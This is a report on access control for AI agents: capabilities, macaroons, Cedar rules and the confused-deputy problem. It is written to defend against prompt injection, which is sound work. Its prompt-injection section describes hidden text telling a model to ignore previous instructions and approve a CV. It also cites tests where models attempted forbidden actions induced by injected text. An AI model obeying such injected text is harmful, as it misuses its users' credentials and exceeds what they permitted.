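# Capability-based and attribute-based access control for AI agents that act for users, and why it is hard to enforce across software supply chains

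## Background: agents, permissions and the confused deputy

Access control determines which people and programs may do what to which resources. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or changing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. Agents mostly act for someone else, using that person's or company's credentials, and they read a lot of text that strangers wrote. Two older approaches to access control apply to agents. Capability-based systems put each permission in an unforgeable token that a program must present to act. Attribute-based systems allow or deny each request using rules about the requester, the action, the resource and the circumstances. Both are hard to enforce when outside suppliers wrote much of the agent's software, because that software usually runs with all the agent's permissions.

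*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose support assistant reads customers' email and can issue refunds. The owner wants the assistant to refund only people with a valid complaint, up to the price they paid. The refund tool has no field for these conditions, only for a payment reference and an amount, and its key works for every order in the shop. If an email contains an instruction to refund some other order, and the model turns it into a correctly formatted request, the software runs it. A format check can reject an amount written as a word, but an attacker's payment reference has the same format as anyone else's. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu describe the general failure, in which a system without explicit controls acts up to the limit of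 what it can do, whatever its owner permitted.

### How an agent works

The language model in an agent only produces text, and software called the harness executes the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and other agents run on the same kind of loop. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with their parameters, and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final answer.

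A call has no effect on the outside world until the harness executes it, so the harness is a natural place for a check. But the results of earlier calls sit in the same prompt as the user's instructions. When the support assistant opens an email, the customer's words become part of the prompt the model uses to produce its next refund request.

Agents usually reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for requests between agents and the servers that offer tools and data. For example, an MCP request to search for otters contains the method "tools/call", the tool name "search" and the argument "otters". The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it announced the July 2026 version. Claude's directory alone lists over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*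 (2026). The new version copies the method and tool name into the headers of each web request, so a gateway between agent and server can approve or refuse calls without opening the body. A gateway that reads only the headers can identify a call to a refund tool but cannot check the refund amount.

### The access matrix

The standard way to describe permissions is a table, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, called the access matrix. Each row represents a domain, a context with its own powers, such as a user's account or a running program. Each column represents an object that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists the operations that the domain may perform on the object, such as "read" and "write". Later work often puts principals in the rows and calls the objects resources. A principal is the person, program or agent in whose name a request is made.

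Most of the table's cells are empty, so systems save space by storing slices of it instead of the whole. An access control list is one column, stored with the resource, that lists who may do what to it. A capability list is one row, stored with the principal, that lists what that principal may use and how. Each entry is a capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves the presenter's right to use the object named on it.

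An access control list works only if the system can reliably establish who is making a request. In Lampson's example, process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9 to another process. The second process receives 6389, 31, 45 and 9, because the system adds the sender's number and the sender cannot alter it. A capability works like a ticket. Holding it is evidence of permission, so the system does not need to know who the holder is.

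In writing on AI, "capability" usually means something a model or system can do, such as write code or find a security hole. Bucci and Lu use it that way when they contrast capability, the technical means to act, with authority, the legitimate right to act. The "capability gates" in Mellafe Zuvic's title are also closer to that sense, because they are lists of the tools a framework makes available to a model and involve no tokens. In the rest of this report, as in access control, a capability is the ticket. "Authority" here means everything a principal can cause to happen, directly or through others, which may be far more than anyone meant to permit.

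Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed eight design principles, of which least privilege and complete mediation matter most for agents. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an error or an attack. This principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. As Bucci and Lu point out, a language model selects its approach only during the task, so policy writers may be unable to list in advance every permission it will need.

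Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be suspicious of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Under this principle, the system must check the amount and recipient of each refund the support assistant tries to make, rather than decide once at the start of the day that the assistant may use the refund tool.

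Security engineers call the component that performs such checks a reference monitor. It compares each attempted access with what the requesting principal may do. Other programs must not be able to alter or bypass it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. Many current systems split the work between a decision point, which evaluates each request against policy, and an enforcement point, which blocks or forwards the request.

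### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A system can check every access and still allow one it should refuse. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff also had it record statistics on which language features people used, in a SYSX file called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory, SYSX. That directory also held BILL, the file with the billing information.

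One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the home files license and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

The relevant part of the access matrix looked like this, and every step complied with it:

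| | Customer's own files | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
| Compiler, when the customer runs it | write | write | write |

The operating system had the file's name and the program's identity, but a request to open a file had no place to specify whose permission the compiler was using. The compiler should have written statistics under the license from Tymshare's staff and debugging output under the customer's own permissions. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate permissions that someone who lacks them can induce it to use. The customer never had permission to write to BILL, but had the authority to destroy it through the compiler.

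The license took effect whenever the compiler ran, whether or not a request mentioned it. Permission that applies automatically, based on which program is running, is called ambient authority. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse only BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Narrowing the compiler's license to STAT, as least privilege recommends, would have protected BILL, but a customer could still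 have named STAT and ruined the statistics.

Tymshare's engineers then added a system call that let the compiler specify which of its two permissions it was using. Soon some programs needed more than two, and the same problem arose with things other than files. Hardy's solution was capabilities. The customer would give the compiler a token that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it, and no customer could give it a token for BILL.

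### Prompt injection

A language model with tools is in much the same position as the compiler. It takes in text from people with few permissions, and the harness acts on its output with someone else's credentials. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, to steer the agent toward the attacker's goal. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as a command.

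SQL injection, the older attack in the article's title, also passes off data as commands, in that case to a database. Programmers can reliably prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from whatever a user typed, so the database never executes the user's text. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token, roughly a fragment of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He says that training, and markings around untrusted text, can make attacks harder, but he considers it very possible that no method will ever stop them all.

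The compiler was also an easier case because Tymshare's customer controlled only one field, the name of an output file, and a programmer could at least look for the lines of code that used it. Text in an email can affect which tool a model calls and every argument of the call, and there is no specific line of code where that influence enters.

Models differ greatly in how often they act on injected text. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's own task. The twelve cheaper models, suited to high volumes of traffic, attempted the action in an average of 60 percent of trials, and the fifteen flagship models did so in an average of 19 percent. These figures count only attempts, because the test environment blocked any real effect. One flagship model made no attempts at all. This is a better result than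 David C's argument might suggest, but resisting a prepared set of attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who keeps trying new wordings.

David C identifies the model as the confused deputy. Mellafe Zuvic instead places the confusion in the harness, the software that executes the model's calls. In this view, the model is an untrusted parser of text, and the harness is at fault for treating a well-formed request as sufficient permission. This view is more useful for system design because the harness is ordinary code, and programmers can make it check each refund against rules that no email can change.

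David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Applied strictly, the rule would take the refund tool away from the support assistant as soon as it opened a customer's email, even though handling customers' email is its job. The rule is easier to follow for an agent that only summarises what it reads.

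Each new connection adds to what a successful prompt injection can reach. An agent connected to a mailbox, a database and a command shell holds the permissions of all three at every step. Semgrep, a code-security company, objected in January 2026 that MCP clients could not restrict a request to the email tools when it originated in an email. An instruction in an email could therefore cause the agent to run a shell command.

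### Code that other people wrote

So far the attacker has controlled only text, and Mellafe Zuvic states this assumption explicitly: the adversary can write emails and web pages but cannot modify the framework, the tools or the policy. The assumption can fail in the software supply chain, which is everything from outside that goes into a finished program: the packages its developers chose, the further packages those depend on, the tools that build it and, for an agent, the MCP servers and the model. Operating systems generally give permissions to a running program as a whole, whoever wrote its parts, so a package for formatting dates can usually read the same files and use the same keys as the agent that includes it. Hardy saw a related problem at Tymshare, where anyone who ran the compiler lent it all of their own permissions. A Trojan horse (a useful-looking program with a hidden harmful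 function) depends on being lent permissions in this way. Protections may also not cover the parts that others supply. The sandbox in Codex, which restricts the files and network addresses that commands can reach, covers only the built-in shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. A hostile package in the same process as the harness may even be able to rewrite the check on refunds, in which case even carefully written rules would not prevent misuse.

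## Capabilities: permission carried in an unforgeable token

Capabilities date from the 1960s, when several people's programs began to share one computer. In Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor, a 1966 design from MIT, each computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it. Programs referred to a segment by its position in the list, so a program could not name a segment that was missing from its own list. A program could also start a second program and grant it some of its capabilities, but it could never grant a right it lacked. It could narrow a capability when granting it, for example by letting the second program execute a segment but not read or change it. Engineers now call this attenuation.

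Several systems of the 1970s used capabilities throughout, including Hydra, the Cambridge CAP computer and KeyKOS, which came from Tymshare, the company whose compiler was the confused deputy. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that all the major capability systems follow one model, object capabilities. In this model, a capability is a reference that a program uses to reach an object, and any program that holds the reference has permission to use the object through it.

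Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list post named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, uses Java to explain the object-capability rules. A program can get a reference to an object only by starting with it, receiving it from another object, or creating the object itself. It can then only invoke the reference or pass it on in a call. Standard Java breaks these rules because its library lets any code open a file by name. Without the parts of the library that do this, Java would be an object-capability language. The language E is built this way. It gives file and network access to a program's starting point, so a program that starts without the network capability cannot reach the network.

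### The compiler repaired

In Hardy's solution, the customer opens the output file under the customer's own permissions and receives a capability, a token that allows writing to that file. The customer passes this token to the compiler instead of the file name. The compiler already holds a capability from the operators for the statistics file, STAT. It writes debugging output with the customer's capability and statistics with the operators'. The customer cannot open BILL, and so cannot pass the compiler a capability for it.

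Separate permissions alone would not have fixed the problem. Miller and colleagues compare a program that holds several permissions to a person with a ring of keys. Suppose customers still supplied file names and the compiler held a key to BILL for billing. If the compiler tried every key until one worked, a customer could again name BILL, and the compiler would open it with the billing key. With Hardy's token, the compiler does not choose a key, because the file and the permission arrive together.

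Semgrep proposed something similar for A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate with each other. An agent summarising a company's first-quarter reports would request a token that lets it read only the folder containing them, for five minutes. If a report contained an instruction to delete all files and the agent followed it, the server would refuse the request because the token does not cover deletion. Injected text can still influence what the agent does within its permissions. A support assistant with a token to refund one customer's order cannot refund anyone else's, but that customer could still persuade it to issue the refund without a valid complaint.

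### Macaroons

A reference is unforgeable only while an operating system or language runtime protects it. A capability passed between web services run by different companies travels as ordinary data, so cryptography has to make it unforgeable. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes such a token, designed at Google and two universities. A macaroon is a bearer token, like a web cookie, so whoever presents it can use it. It also carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and any holder can add more.

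The construction uses HMAC, a keyed hash. This function takes a secret key and a message and produces a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or work back from the value to the key. In the paper's main example, a storage service creates a macaroon for an online forum that keeps its data there in numbered chunks. The service picks a secret root key K and a public identifier that lets it find K again later. It then adds three restrictions, and each time it uses the previous signature as the key for the next hash:

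| Text in the token | Signature at this step |
|---|---|
| identifier | s0 = HMAC(K, identifier) |
| chunk is between 100 and 500 | s1 = HMAC(s0, "chunk is between 100 and 500") |
| operation is read or write | s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation is read or write") |
| time is before 3pm on 1 May 2013 | s3 = HMAC(s2, "time is before 3pm on 1 May 2013") |

The forum receives the identifier, the three restrictions and s3, but not K or the earlier signatures. To let one user read chunk 235, it computes s4 = HMAC(s3, "chunk is 235") and s5 = HMAC(s4, "operation is read"), then gives the user the identifier, all five restrictions and s5. It can do this without contacting the storage service.

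When the user makes a request, the storage service looks up K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s5. It then checks every restriction against the request. If the user tries to write to chunk 235, the signature is correct but the last restriction fails. If the user deletes that restriction, the token needs s4 as its signature, and the user cannot get s4 from s5. Adding "chunk is between 1 and 1000" would not help, because all the restrictions must hold.

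A restriction can also require proof from someone else. The forum could require that the user has logged in as "bob" at a separate authentication service. The forum creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the macaroon, one for the authentication service and one for the storage service. After checking the login, the authentication service uses the key to make a second macaroon, perhaps valid for a few minutes and from one network address. The user's software binds the second macaroon to the first, so that no recipient can reuse it elsewhere, and sends both to the storage service. The storage service can verify the proof without knowing who bob is or having any relationship with the authentication service.

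The main drawback is that only the storage service can check its macaroons. Checking requires K, and anyone with K can also create a macaroon with no restrictions. Biscuit, a later token format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs with a private key, and any service can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create new tokens. A company could therefore let fifty services verify its tokens without giving any of them the private key. According to Semgrep, holders can also narrow a Biscuit's permissions offline, and its restrictions are written in Datalog, a language for logical rules. Public-key signatures take more computation than keyed hashes, especially over a long chain.

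Macaroons also have practical drawbacks. They have no formal standard, and the library that serves as one in practice is quirky and not widely liked, according to slides by Madden (2024) on using macaroons with OAuth, the common standard for giving apps access to accounts.

### Seven aspects of sharing

*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares the two approaches using seven aspects of sharing that Marc Stiegler identified. People rely on all seven in the physical world, but current online systems do not fully support them. In the table, Alice owns a file and has given Bob access, and Bob wants to involve Carol.

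| Aspect | Access control list | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic: sharing happens without undue delay | Bob waits for Alice to edit the list | Bob passes on a token himself |
| Attenuated: people can share part of a permission | Alice can give Bob read access only, but a program Bob runs usually gets everything he has | Any holder can narrow the token |
| Chained: recipients can share further | Every step goes back to Alice | Each holder can add a step |
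| Composable: one request can use permissions from several people | The system usually merges them under one identity | The request carries a separate token for each |
| Revocable: people can take a permission back | Alice deletes an entry | Alice needs a mechanism she set up earlier, or an expiry time |
| Accountable: each sharer can name a responsible party | The log shows that Alice added Carol, not that Bob asked her to | A signed chain records each step, but a copied bearer token does not |
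| Cross-organization: sharing works between organizations that do not trust each other | Carol needs an account that Alice's system recognises | Alice's system can check the token itself |

When Alice is away, Bob's quickest option under an access control list is to give Carol his password. Carol then has all of Bob's permissions, the log records her actions as his, and he has to change his password to shut her out. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation, as opposed to delegation, in which Carol's access is separate from Bob's and the log shows which of them acted.

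The same problem is worse with agents. Some agents exist for only seconds, so adding each one to an access control list and then removing it is impractical. A server is therefore likely to use a longer-lived identity, such as the user who wrote the prompt, which gives the agent all of that user's permissions.

### The dispute over revocation, leaks and audit

Access control lists have a clear advantage over capabilities in revocation, because Alice can delete Bob's entry at any time, but nobody can remove a reference from Bob's program. Miller and colleagues quote Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote in 2001 that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible".

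Their reply is a method that Redell described in 1974. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to an object called Carol. She gives him a reference to a forwarder, a small object that passes every message on to Carol, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. If she turns it off, Bob still holds a capability but can no longer use it to reach Carol. If he has shared his reference with Ted, Ted loses access too. The method answers the objection only if Alice plans ahead, because she cannot add a switch after giving Bob a direct reference to Carol.

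Critics also argued that capabilities leak. In 1984 Boebert described a system with a secret level and a public level, whose rules were meant to stop secrets from reaching the public level. A program at the public level stores its capability to write to public memory in that same memory. A program at the secret level can read public memory, so it gets the capability and uses it to write secrets there.

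This attack assumes that a program can store a capability anywhere it can store data. Miller and colleagues note that most capability systems keep the two apart, so the secret program could read public data but not obtain capabilities from it. An object-capability system also limits who can receive a reference. Alice can pass one to Bob only if she already has a reference to Bob, so a group of programs with no connection to Bob cannot leak anything to him by this route. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, two of the same researchers, traces the supposed impossibility proofs to analyses that covered only the arrangement of access rights.

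These replies do not apply to bearer tokens. Miller and colleagues accept that both objections are true of capabilities that work like copyable keys, and that Boebert's argument is valid wherever a system cannot tell data from capabilities. A macaroon is a string of characters, so it can go wherever text can. A language model's prompt clearly fails to separate data from capabilities, since a token pasted into it is just more text, which the model may repeat in an email or a public comment. The harness can restore the separation by keeping the tokens itself and letting the model refer to them only by number, much as programs did in the 1966 design. An attacker who extracts the number then cannot use it elsewhere.

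Revoking bearer tokens is less of a problem than the objection suggests. Birgisson and colleagues list several methods, including tokens that last only seconds, requirements for fresh proof, and lists of cancelled tokens, but each requires either frequent renewal or a check against information held elsewhere. A service cut off from that information will accept a stolen token until it expires.

The critics have a stronger case on audit, which is not one of the three "myths" that the 2003 paper tackles. An access control list shows in one place who may use a file, but no such list exists for capabilities that people have passed among themselves. Bucci and colleagues answer that a chain of signed delegations shows who is responsible at each step. If Dave misuses a file, Alice can hold Bob responsible, Bob can hold Carol responsible, and so on to Dave, even if Alice has never heard of him. This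 works for investigating misuse, but it does not tell Alice in advance who could open the file. A basic macaroon gives her less information, because an added restriction does not record who added it and two people holding the same macaroon cannot be told apart.

Bucci and colleagues consider it counterproductive to forbid recipients to share a token. If a recipient, Bob, cannot delegate to Carol, he can still give her his secret or make requests for her, and either way the log shows only Bob. Access control lists have the same weakness, so leaks through a willing holder are not a reason to prefer one approach over the other.

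Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, reported that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper. Jerry Leichter called it a nice piece of work but a polemic that "cheats a bit". He argued that it answers each complaint about capabilities with an extension but never allows access control lists to be extended in the same way. The operating system VMS, for example, combined a file's own list with others for the process, the group and the whole system, so that permissions could depend on which program was running. Leichter also thought that the paper used examples that suit capabilities. Frantz replied that the paper uses no extensions to the object-capability model.

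The forwarder, at least, is not an extension, because any program in such a system can create one as an ordinary object. Leichter's complaint is still partly justified. The paper criticizes access control lists for treating a user's programs as one subject, but it says that this is how such systems work in practice, not a logical necessity, so a better-designed list could narrow that gap. The paper calls only one difference impossible to remove. Because a list is stored with the resource, a requester must name the resource separately from the permission to use it, and this separation allowed a customer to name BILL.

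### Ratings of current specifications

Zagidulin and Caballero (2026), in *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a consensus draft of a Decentralized Identity Foundation working group, rate existing specifications for use with agents. They adapt Stiegler's list. They drop composability, which every capability system has, and add resistance to confused deputies and the ability to express policies. Their main verdicts are as follows:

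| | Attenuated | Accountable | Resists confused deputy | Expresses policies | Chainable | Cross-organization | Revocable by holder or chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zCaps | yes | partial | yes | partial | yes | yes | yes |
| UCAN | yes | partial | yes | partial | yes | yes | yes |
| KYA-OS | yes | yes | yes | partial | yes | partial | partial |
| OAuth 2.0/2.1 | through its server only | yes, if clients use their own keys | partial | partial | partial | yes | partial |
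| AAuth | partial | yes | in three of four modes | partial | yes | yes | partial |
| Cedar | partial | yes | no | yes | no | partial | partial |
| AuthZEN | no | partial | no | partial | no | no | partial |

UCAN, zCaps and KYA-OS are capability systems that use signed certificates. In UCAN, the holder of a certificate for the command "/crud", which covers creating, reading, updating and deleting, can sign a narrower one for "/crud/read". KYA-OS builds on zCaps and adds a record of which person or organization is responsible for an agent. OAuth and AAuth, a newer draft designed for agents, keep authority on a server that issues tokens. Cedar is a language for writing access rules, and AuthZEN is a protocol for asking a decision point whether to allow a request.

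The criteria favour capabilities, since most of them come from a list of things that current online systems do badly, but Zagidulin and Caballero find no specification that meets all seven criteria. zCaps and UCAN identify each party only by a key, so an auditor needs other records to tell whether that party is an agent or the company behind it. Identity-based systems make that distinction more easily. The confused-deputy ratings depend on how narrow the tokens are. A zCap for a web address that covers a whole folder protects the files outside it, but an attacker can still steer the agent to the wrong file inside.

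The scorecard has no entry for macaroons or Biscuit, but Zagidulin and Caballero call bearer tokens dangerous at any layer of such a system, mainly because anyone who steals one can use it and tokens tend to end up in logs and prompts. The three capability systems they rate all require the user of a certificate to prove possession of a matching private key, so a copied certificate is useless by itself. This protection fails if the agent reveals the key. The editors therefore want a more predictable component outside the agent to hold the key, whereas KYA-OS leaves it with the agent's own process by default.

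The ratings for policies show a gap in all three. zCaps reserve a place for extra restrictions, though deployed systems leave it empty. UCAN defines how to write conditions but has no shared vocabulary for limits on further delegation. KYA-OS standardises only an expiry date and a maximum amount of money. Cedar, by contrast, supports detailed rules but has no token to carry them. Zagidulin and Caballero suggest putting rules in a language like Cedar inside a chain of capabilities. Anyone passing on a token could then prove that its restrictions were at least as strict as before, and the resource's own verifier would apply them to each request.

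## Attribute-based rules and who writes them

Cedar, which Zagidulin and Caballero suggest putting inside a chain of capabilities, is a language for attribute-based access control (ABAC). The usual definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines ABAC as a method that grants or denies a subject's request using attributes of the subject and the object, environment conditions, and policies written in terms of those attributes and conditions. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department: cardiology". Environment conditions, such as the time or the current threat level, do not depend on the subject or the object.

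The guide's example is a hospital with a rule that nurse practitioners in cardiology may view the records of heart patients. When a new nurse practitioner joins cardiology, the hospital records her job and department, and the rule covers her at once. Whoever wrote the rule did not need to know about her. With access control lists, someone would have to add her to the list for each record and remove her when she left. People often forget to remove users, who then accumulate permissions over the years. An ABAC system decides each request when it is made, so a change of department takes effect at the next request.

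### The path of a request

NIST divides the work of attribute-based access control among four components. Suppose the shop's support assistant tries to refund 150 dollars. A manager has already written the refund rules at the policy administration point, where people create, test and store policies. The assistant's tool call arrives at the enforcement point, typically a gateway in front of the refund tool. The gateway holds the call and queries the decision point to find out whether to allow it.

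The decision point identifies the rules that apply and the attributes they need. It gets their values from the policy information point, which might look up the user's role in the staff directory and the order's price in the sales database. It then evaluates the rules and returns "allow" or "deny", and the enforcement point accordingly forwards the call to the refund tool or refuses it.

These components can run on different machines, and one central decision point can serve many gateways. Looking up attributes takes time, so some systems fetch them in advance. That brings back the problem Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, since a decision based on the morning's staff directory may be wrong by the afternoon.

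A correct rule can also give the wrong result because of a bad attribute. Different offices usually manage different attributes, and they may use different words for the same thing. Hu and colleagues give the example of one organization that calls a role "Job Lead" while another calls it "Task Lead", so a rule written for one title will not match the other. Someone could also change the label on a file to get access to it. Hu and colleagues suggest binding labels to their objects with a cryptographic signature, which reveals any change.

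### Attributes that suit agents

Many companies assign permissions by role, so a manager has different permissions from an analyst. This works for people because their jobs stay much the same for months, but the permissions an agent needs change with every task. If the support assistant's role includes refunds, it can issue them even while answering a question about opening hours.

A company could create narrower roles, but it would soon have too many. Hu and colleagues call this "role explosion" and give the example of a hospital that wants access to depend on a person's location and recent privacy training as well as their job. For an agent, the right permission might be to refund up to 30 dollars on order 1042 this afternoon, which would require a role that has one member and lasts a few hours.

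Rules over attributes can express such limits directly. The following attributes are useful for agents:

| Attribute | Example of a rule | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| User | Only refund staff may start a refund | Login service |
| Agent | The summarising agent may read email but not send it | Platform that started the agent |
| Task | The agent may touch only the order in the open ticket | Ticket system |
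| Arguments | Refunds must be under 200 dollars | The tool call itself |
| Data label | Customer records may not go to outside addresses | System that stores the data |
| Time | No refunds outside office hours | Server clock |

Injected text can influence the arguments, but a rule can still set a limit on one, because the tool will act on the same number that the rule checked. Using an argument as evidence is much riskier. If the refund tool had a field for the reason, a rule requiring "valid complaint" in that field would only check what the model wrote. The other attributes in the table are more reliable, provided they come from the listed source and not from the model.

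### How Cedar decides

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released Cedar as open source. Each Cedar rule has an effect, which is either "permit" or "forbid". It also has a scope, which specifies the principals, actions and resources it covers, and it may have conditions, which start with "when" or "unless". AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out how the rules combine:

1. If any forbid rule matches the request, Cedar denies it.
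2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, Cedar allows it.
3. If no rule matches, Cedar denies it.

The order of the rules makes no difference, and no rule refers to another. An "unless" clause exempts some requests from a forbid rule, but those requests still need a permit rule to allow them.

Cedar denies everything by default, and forbid rules protect against permits that are too broad. In an example from AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, one rule permits all users to view a model's results and another forbids viewing results marked as highly sensitive. If a colleague later adds a broader permit, the sensitive results stay blocked. A forbid rule with no conditions matches every request, and AWS's *Common policy patterns* recommends it as an emergency switch that stops every tool behind a gateway.

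AWS added Cedar rules to AgentCore, its platform for running agents, in December 2025. The announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, contains a rule that would suit the support assistant. With simpler names, it looks like this:

```
permit (user, process_refund, shop_gateway)
when { user.role == "refund-agent" && amount < 200 }
```

The role comes from the token with which the user logged in, and the amount comes from the tool call. If this is the only rule, three requests turn out as follows:

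| Role | Amount | Does the rule match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund-agent | 150 | Yes | Allow |
| refund-agent | 200 | No, because 200 is not less than 200 | Deny |
| sales | 50 | No, because the role is different | Deny |

The gateway blocks a 5,000-dollar refund whatever an email tells the assistant to do, but the rule does not restrict which order can be refunded. If an injected instruction leads the assistant to refund 150 dollars on a stranger's order, the request satisfies the rule and the refund goes through.

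### What a rule in AgentCore can mention

A Cedar policy normally comes with a schema, which lists the types, actions and attributes that its rules may use. AgentCore generates this schema from the tool manifest, the list of tools and parameters that the MCP servers behind the gateway provide. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action and each parameter becomes a typed field, so a whole-number parameter gets Cedar's type "Long". The schema catches some mistakes early. For example, a rule that misspells "amount" as "amuont" fails validation, whereas without a schema it might never match.

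The generated schema also limits rules to the caller's identity, the arguments of the current call and little else. The resource is always the gateway, and authors cannot define new types such as "order" or "customer". The shop's owner can therefore limit a refund to the price the customer paid only if the tool takes that price as an argument, which the model supplies. The schema has no field for the time, data labels or the results of earlier calls. A rule can get information about the task only from the user's login token, and only when the caller logs in with OAuth. For callers who use AWS's own identity system, rules can only match patterns in their identifiers.

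A company can get around some of these limits by putting its own tool in front of the supplier's. The shop could build a refund tool that takes only an order number and looks up the price itself. The check is then part of the tool's code, which Cedar's analysis does not cover.

Tool suppliers have a good deal of influence over the rules because they write the manifest and decide what its fields mean. Suppose a refund tool counts in cents and the shop caps refunds at 20,000, or 200 dollars. If an update makes the tool count in dollars, the rule will still pass validation, but it will allow refunds of up to 20,000 dollars.

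### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so under the refund rule the assistant could issue a hundred refunds of 150 dollars in an hour. Some other component must keep the history and pass the relevant facts to Cedar to enforce a limit on the daily total, or to stop an agent from sending email after it has opened a confidential file.

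Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, do this for an agent that works with medical records. One of their rules limits each session to one patient. Code outside Cedar finds the first patient in the session and the patient in the current call, and compares the two. It passes the result to Cedar as a true-or-false value, and the rule forbids the call if the patients differ.

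Most of the work and most of the possible mistakes are therefore in code that Cedar's tools do not analyse. Some of this code is rough. For example, it checks whether a user has asked for urgent treatment by searching their messages for words such as "rush" and "asap".

Rules also differ in what happens when a fact is missing. One of Mondl and colleagues' rules requires confirmation before any change to a record, and it blocks the change if the session history is unavailable. But their one-patient rule applies only when the history is available, so without it the call goes ahead. The call is allowed because their policy starts with a rule that permits everything, which overrides Cedar's default of denying anything not explicitly permitted.

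AWS Greenlight, released as a preview on 1 December 2026, checks an agent's calls against rules that can depend on what has already happened in the task. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson, who says that before the rules take effect, a solver also checks the possible orders of tool calls for any that would break a rule. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that it looks for combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended.

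The proofs differ from ordinary tests, which cover only the cases that someone thought to try. But Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, overstates the strength of the resulting rules by calling them "unbreakable". Dickson points out that the proofs assume each tool correctly reports what it did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover what follows. Anyone who uses tools from outside suppliers has to take these reports largely on trust. Dickson also notes that a rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling.

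### Who writes the rules

A missing or mistaken access rule is hard to notice. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a memory error, which can crash a program and so be noticed. When one user reads another's record, the program keeps running, and the read is a fault only if a policy prohibits it. The code seldom states that policy, so somebody has to write down what the agent may do, in enough detail for a machine to enforce it.

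Someone who knows the business is the obvious person to write the rules. A refund manager, for example, knows what the refund limit should be and why. But writing rules by hand is slow, and a standing policy tends to be broad because it has to allow for every task the agent might get. Hong and colleagues, whose medical project Mondl and colleagues built on, had a policy of 88 rules in English and wrote code by hand to check 23 of them.

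Another approach is to generate a narrow policy for each task. *Progent* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language for allowing or forbidding tool calls according to their arguments. People can write these policies, or a language model can draft one from the user's request. If the user asks an agent to pay the rent, the model might draft a policy that allows a transfer only to the landlord. Such a policy can be much tighter than a standing one, and the model can finish the first draft before the agent reads any untrusted text.

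The landlord's account number may be in an email that the agent doesn't open until later in the task, so Progent lets the model update the policy as new information arrives. The model may then rely on text written by an attacker when it decides whether to allow more. Having a person approve each update would reduce this risk, but that person would have to be available throughout the task.

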